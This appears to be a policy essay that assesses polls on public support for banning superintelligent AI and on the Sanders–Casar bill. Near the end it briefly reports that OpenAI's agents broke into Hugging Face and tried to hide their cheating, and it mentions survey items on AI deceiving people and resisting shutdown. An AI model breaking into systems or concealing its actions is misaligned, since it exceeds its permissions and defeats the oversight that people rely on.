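| Bought in to superhuman AI | 23% | 15% | 13% |
| Not bought in to expert-level AI | 45% | 58% | 71% (probably 61%) |
| Bought in to expert-level AI | 21% | 16% | 18% |

Opposition to superhuman AI is 23 points higher among the highest scorers than among the lowest. With roughly 480 people in the high group and 300 in the low group, chance could account for about 7 points, but not the whole difference.

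For expert-level AI the pattern is weaker than it looks, because the report seems to contain a misprint. It lists 71% of high scorers as not bought in, 20% as ambiguous and 18% as bought in, which adds up to 109%. If the first figure should be 61%, the total is 99%, and the share not bought in across the three groups of scorers averages 57%, which matches the figure Bryson Gillette reports for everyone. In that case high scorers were hardly more opposed than moderate ones. The report has at least one other error. Its summary puts the share of people bought in to expert-level AI at just under one in ten, but its tables give 17%.

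The way Bryson Gillette built the score also favours FLI's conclusion. Questions that nearly everyone gets right do little to separate high scorers from the rest, so the harder ones, including those on deception and shutdown, matter most. Someone who believes that AI deceives people and resists being switched off will score higher, and will naturally be more worried about superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette could check how much this matters by recalculating the scores without those two questions.

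Age may also explain some of the pattern. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older, and older people were more likely to oppose both kinds of AI. Some of the low scorers may not have been paying attention. Between 48% and 52% of them called each of six dangers of superhuman AI, including human extinction and a concentration of power, a good reason not to develop it. People clicking through a survey would be expected to produce similar figures for every question, and Bryson Gillette's account of the survey's method mentions no attention checks.

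The result is reversed when people describe their own familiarity with AI. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge of AI, 46% supported unrestricted development. Among people who were not bought in to superhuman AI, 55% said they had no knowledge or only a basic understanding, and 27% had never used AI tools. An opponent of the ban could reasonably argue that the people most familiar with AI fear it least.

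FLI could reply that a test is more reliable than people's own claims of experience. Bryson Gillette found that people who claimed experience with AI held views similar to those of people who scored low on the test. This reply is weaker against the AI workers, who do more than claim experience, though many of them also earn their living from the technology.

On balance, the score is decent evidence that people's opposition to superhuman AI isn't merely due to not knowing what AI can do. It doesn't measure whether they understand a prohibition. The questions were about AI's abilities, and someone could get all 16 right without ever having considered how a government would enforce a ban, or what it would do if China kept developing the technology.

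### When would the public have bought in?

The statement gives no threshold for "strong public buy-in" and no way to measure it. The phrase could mean a majority in a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature. It is also unclear which public has to agree, since superintelligence would affect people far beyond the country that built it.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reported FLI's poll as showing 64% agreement with it. A reader asked in reply whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the statement's conditions. A supporter could answer that the inventors of the mobile phone did not warn that it might kill everyone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, argued along these lines in FLI's press release, describing the statement as a proposal to require adequate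 safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. But that description covers only the first condition. Even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, the prohibition would remain until the public wanted it lifted.

Mowshowitz also records a dispute that bears on which policies a poll can be used to justify. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that any concrete version of the ban would be much less pleasant to sign, and that enforcing it could require a global body with dangerous powers. Tegmark answered that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice.

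Tegmark's analogy is a good defence of asking people about a principle. If he is right, legislators could treat the 64% as an instruction to work out a law. They would still need to find out whether people supported that law once they knew its drawbacks, and Ball objects that those drawbacks are the whole difficulty.

The number of signatures on the statement has become a second measure of support. FLI counted almost 65,000 in its October 2025 newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The statement's website has since shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Most of the signatures therefore came in the first days, when the launch was in the news.

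### The February 2026 poll

FLI's next poll used a different method, surveying 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026. FLI published the results in March to support its Pro-Human AI Declaration, which ControlAI and PauseAI have endorsed. This time FLI checked whether people were paying attention by asking about fictional politicians and policies, and weighted the answers accordingly. The margin of error was 4.7 points, about twice that of the 2025 survey.

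In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), respondents had to choose between pairs of opposing statements. In one pair, 80% chose the statement in which humans stay in charge of AI, and 10% chose the one in which AI progress moves fast with few rules. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 89% chose the first statement, as did 73% of Donald Trump's. The institute called this a "clear public mandate" for guardrails.

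Because nobody can support both sides of a pair, this design would have prevented the contradictions of 2025. But the fairness of a forced choice depends on the alternatives offered. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives the full wording. The winning statement combined human control with protecting children and families, privacy rights, limits on concentrated power and holding companies to account, so a parent who cared only about chatbots and children had good reason to choose it. The losing statement proposed narrow liability for AI companies and leaving what works to be decided by markets.

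None of FLI's six pairs included a middle option of continuing development under strict rules, which voters preferred to a ban in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. None mentioned superintelligence either, so the 80% figure can support a mandate for guardrails but not for a prohibition.

For superintelligence, FLI went back to asking whether people agreed. The question closely followed FLI's own statement, including the two conditions, and did not define superintelligence. Respondents had already read all six pairs. Agreement was 69%, with 9% against and 24% not sure. Comparing this with the 64% of 2025 can't show a trend, because the 2025 survey asked adults to choose among several answers after reading a description, while this one asked likely voters whether they agreed with a sentence. Of the seven principles about keeping humans in charge, the prohibition had the lowest agreement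 and the most people who were unsure.

The survey's last question showed people FLI's 33 principles two at a time and asked which of the two they supported more. FLI's write-up omits this question, though the published results include it. Human control of AI ranked first, chosen in 70% of its pairings, with protecting children from exploitation just behind. The prohibition on superintelligence ranked 26th, chosen in 43%.

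FLI could fairly point out that a ban on AI designed to improve itself, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction came sixth, with 61%. Such a ban would cover much of what makes superintelligence frightening, and it may have drawn more support because its wording included specific dangers.

The principle that decisions about AI's role in society should require democratic support came last, with 30%, although 66% had agreed with it when asked about it on its own. When the 2025 respondents were asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, they most often chose international scientific organisations, not elected politicians. National regulators were close behind.

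## What other polls show, and whether politicians lag the public

Early polls on the six-month pause that FLI requested in March 2023 got different results with different wording. YouGov asked Americans three versions of a question that mentioned FLI's open letter, and found 58% to 61% in support and 19% to 23% opposed. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, repeated the question in more neutral terms for the research group Rethink Priorities. One of YouGov's versions said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Elsey and Moss wrote only that "some" had, and added the view of other leaders who disagreed. From the answers of 2,444 adults, they estimated that 51% of Americans supported a pause, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral.

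A drop of 7 to 10 points can turn a comfortable majority into a bare one, though supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one. The neutral wording may not explain all of the drop. One of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of the opposing view, and 60% still supported the pause. Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents from a different online pool, which could explain part of the drop.

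Elsey and Moss found a bigger gap on a question that Monmouth University had asked in almost the same words three months earlier. When they asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, 70% said yes and 21% said no. Monmouth had found 55% in favour and 41% against. Anyone who relies on a single poll about AI should probably allow for an error of ten points or more, several times the usual margin.

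These results are three years old. Rethink Priorities warned at the time that the topic was new to most respondents, who might be giving "pseudo-opinions" instead of views they really held. Americans have since had time to learn about AI, and many have come to like it less. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% eleven months earlier.

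### Regulation, slowing and a ban

Pollsters who do not campaign on AI have asked many questions about regulation and the speed of AI development, but far fewer about a ban. Several also sample people at random, which the campaigners' pollsters mostly do not. Quinnipiac dialled random phone numbers and interviewed 1,397 adults for its March 2026 poll. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, which recruits its panel at random and is run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In Britain, NatCen invited 5,650 members of its randomly recruited panel in autumn 2024, and 3,513 responded.

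The table below compares their results with those of Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. It also includes a Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters, which Mousicos covered shortly before the American midterm elections. Bryson Gillette is less independent of AI safety groups than Pew or Rutgers, because it ran FLI's 2025 survey.

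| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NatCen, UK, Oct–Nov 2024 | Laws regulating the use of AI | 72% support |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Whether the government does enough to regulate the use of AI | 74% not enough, 13% enough |
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
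| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | The speed at which AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | The speed at which AI is developing | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

The campaigners are right that most people in both countries want regulation, and the Rutgers result suggests that they still want it when the alternative comes with the promise of innovation. But NatCen and Quinnipiac asked about regulating the *use* of AI, and NatCen's respondents had just answered questions about facial recognition, welfare assessments and mental health chatbots. Their support for new laws is at least as consistent with the British government's preference for regulating AI where it is used as with ControlAI's wish to control what companies build.

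Polls by Pew and AP-NORC, taken seven months apart, got almost the same result, which is good evidence that nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Other pollsters' results vary more. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports figures of 70% from polling by Semafor and Gallup and 44% from a Politico survey.

People can also think that AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to slow it down. The CBS News poll, in which respondents preferred slowing AI to stopping it, comes closer to testing that. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. "Careful" development is easy to agree with, but the question at least gave a reason for going faster.

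Elena Simperl of King's College London says the British public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better (Greenberg, *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*). The main findings in King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) are about jobs and the economy. Seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic impact, and one in five expected civil unrest. These worries fit a desire for a slowdown at least as well as they fit Simperl's reading, and ControlAI's 2023 poll, which did ask about a slowdown, found 57% in favour.

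The evidence on a ban is the thinnest. Bryson Gillette defined superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. In its poll, 58% opposed companies building it, close to the 60% in ControlAI's polls and the 64% in FLI's, so the campaigners do not seem to have produced their majorities by slanting the questions. However, people can oppose what a company does without wanting a law against it. When the AI Policy Institute offered mandatory safety standards as an alternative, only 21% chose a ban.

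Quinnipiac found something similar when it asked about a much more familiar subject, what the federal government should do about AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements. A complete ban was the choice of 38%, while 45% wanted advertisers to have to disclose them and 11% wanted no regulation. In ControlAI's 2023 poll, 86% of British voters supported banning deepfakes. Deepfakes sound nastier than AI-generated images, and the countries differ, but Quinnipiac's milder option of disclosure probably explains a good part of the gap.

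### How much the issue matters to voters

People can want something without basing their vote on it. AI Impacts' 2023 figure of under 1% who put AI first is only slightly out of date. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

In the same survey, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Nearly all of them, 25% of voters, left AI out of their top two issues. Only about 2 points out of 27, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, put AI in their top two, compared with 6% of all voters. Such a small difference is hard to understand if people mean what they say. Perhaps some of them mean it but think politicians can do nothing. More likely, many people call extinction "likely" when a pollster raises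 it and then stop thinking about it.

Fox News released a poll the day before The Argument began its survey. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 40% of voters thought it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation and another 37% thought it very urgent. So 77% called the issue urgent when asked about it alone, but 6% put it in their top two when The Argument asked about it alongside other issues. Politicians planning a re-election campaign will care more about the 6%, even though campaigners will quote the 77%.

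British polls show a similar pattern. YouGov surveyed 1,287 UK adults in December 2025 and found 75% concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 45% who were only "somewhat" concerned. YouGov reported in September 2026 that worry was growing. But when the Office for National Statistics asked in June 2026 about the most important issues facing the country, people most often named the cost of living (88%), the NHS (78%) and the economy (70%).

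Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks this could change quickly. He points out that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular in American polls for years, but that the polls gave little warning of how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it. Soon after his survey, AI made frightening news when OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July.

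The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first real test. A few days beforehand, Mousicos wrote that fears about AI could influence the result. Afterwards, Transformer, whose publisher receives money from FLI, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it found that campaign groups backed by the AI industry had done poorly, while those favouring safety rules had done well, and that strong legislation had become much more likely.

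The ballot measures were mostly about data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. When Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local data centre why they opposed it, 72% mentioned electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence can count these voters as allies against the industry, but people who voted against a data centre to avoid higher electricity bills were not voting on superintelligence.

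### The Sanders–Casar bill

The nearest American equivalent of ControlAI's bill comes from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont and one of the country's best-known politicians, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office on 3 September 2026, announced the bill. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator has written safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

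Six days later the polling firm Data for Progress released a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68% supported the proposal, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The article does not name a sponsor or quote the question. A bigger limitation is that Sanders and Casar did not unveil the bill's text until 23 September, so respondents can only have judged a short description.

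That description covered two policies, a temporary pause and a permanent ban. Someone who wanted a pause until new safety rules were ready had good reason to say yes, whatever they thought about the ban. The poll therefore conflicts less with the AI Policy Institute's result than it appears to. Only 7% gave neither answer, whereas 24% were unsure when FLI asked about prohibiting superintelligence in February 2026. Asking about the pause and the ban separately would be more informative.

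Voters in the poll had no chance to consider a clause in the bill's full text that might ban some existing AI models. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to hide their cheating. Read literally, a ban on systems able to deceive people might already apply to the models behind those agents, although a regulator could interpret the clause narrowly and Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI.

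### Do politicians lag?

Axios reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get in Congress. Sanders and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had earlier proposed a bill to pause the building of AI data centres. Mollenkamp, in *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts*, considered that bill unlikely to advance while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but President Trump can still veto what they pass.

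In BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*, Sanders accuses Congress of ignoring the public. But the 97% who agree that AI safety needs rules include nearly everyone who would vote against his bill, so that figure is weaker evidence of a lag than polls on regulation in general. Quinnipiac found 69% dissatisfied with the government's efforts in April 2025 and 74% in March 2026, and Mousicos noted in October that Congress had still passed no federal law on AI.

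Some Democrats think their own party is behind the voters. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) describes likely presidential candidates avoiding the subject. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, called the party "overly cautious" and warned that Vice President JD Vance could take up the issue first. In the same article, though, midterm candidates were quicker to back a pause on data centres, including Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan. Politicians seem able to keep up with the public on issues that affect how people vote. New laws come more slowly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that lawmakers in about a dozen states were considering bans on building data centres, but that the bills making progress were mostly modest.

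Democrats are also more worried about AI than Republicans, which the national figures don't show. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. Republican politicians who resist strict rules therefore differ much less from their own voters than from the public as a whole.

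### Whether showing politicians a poll changes their votes

Campaigners who send polls to politicians assume that politicians would act differently if they knew what the public wanted. Political scientists have tested this with legislators, though not on AI. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposal. Before the vote, they gave a randomly chosen half of the state's representatives the results for their own districts. Those representatives were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

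For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Despite repeated reminders, only 11% opened it, and those who did were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought.

The New Mexico legislators received a local poll result on a simple question just before they voted on it. Polls on superintelligence usually report national figures on an unfamiliar policy when no vote is near. The AI Policy Institute's January 2026 survey of contested districts came closer to the New Mexico conditions, but its 2,830 respondents are probably too few to give each member of Congress a reliable figure for their own district. A campaigner who took this research seriously would spend less on national polls and more on large local ones, and would save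 them for the week of a vote.

### Should they follow the polls?

Many politicians know the poll results and think they should do something else. Their best argument is that people answering a poll can say what they want without choosing what to give up. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor, makes this point about a universal basic income, which voters say they would support if AI destroyed jobs. Some may be picturing $15,000 a year and others $50,000, and they have not thought through what either would involve. The same objection applies to polls about pausing AI, since a pause is at least as vague.

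For many politicians, the main drawback of a pause is losing ground to China. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, called the data centre moratorium "China First", according to BeInCrypto. Trump told the UN in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, declined to endorse Sanders and Casar's ban. He praised them for taking the danger seriously but asked for a "more measured approach", and he wants an enforceable agreement between the United States and China. Casar's bill would have the government seek one too, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not one was reached.

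The public seems less worried about China than its politicians are. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. A critic could reply that respondents rated each goal separately and were not asked how much of a Chinese lead they would accept in return for safety.

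A University of Maryland survey suggests that people can support a ban after hearing the case against it. Researchers gave Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that enemies who ignored the treaty would gain an advantage. Afterwards, 74% still wanted the treaty. Autonomous weapons are easier to picture than superintelligence, so the result may not carry over. Neither ControlAI nor FLI appears to have tested its own proposal this way, though they should if they are as confident in public opinion as they say.

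Campaigners also respond to the idea that politicians should use their own judgement by arguing that AI companies help to form it. Trump held a summit in late September with the heads of AI companies, including representatives of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI. Sanders argues that regulation should follow the views of voters, not technology companies. Casar objects to letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry."

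This is a good reason for politicians to give public opinion more weight, since people who cannot attend a summit have few other ways to be heard between elections. It does not settle which policy politicians should choose, and the public does not want to leave that choice to them. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either party. People surveyed for the Future of Life Institute in 2025 ranked scientific organisations first among those who should decide how advanced AI develops, and ranked the companies building it as high as fourth.
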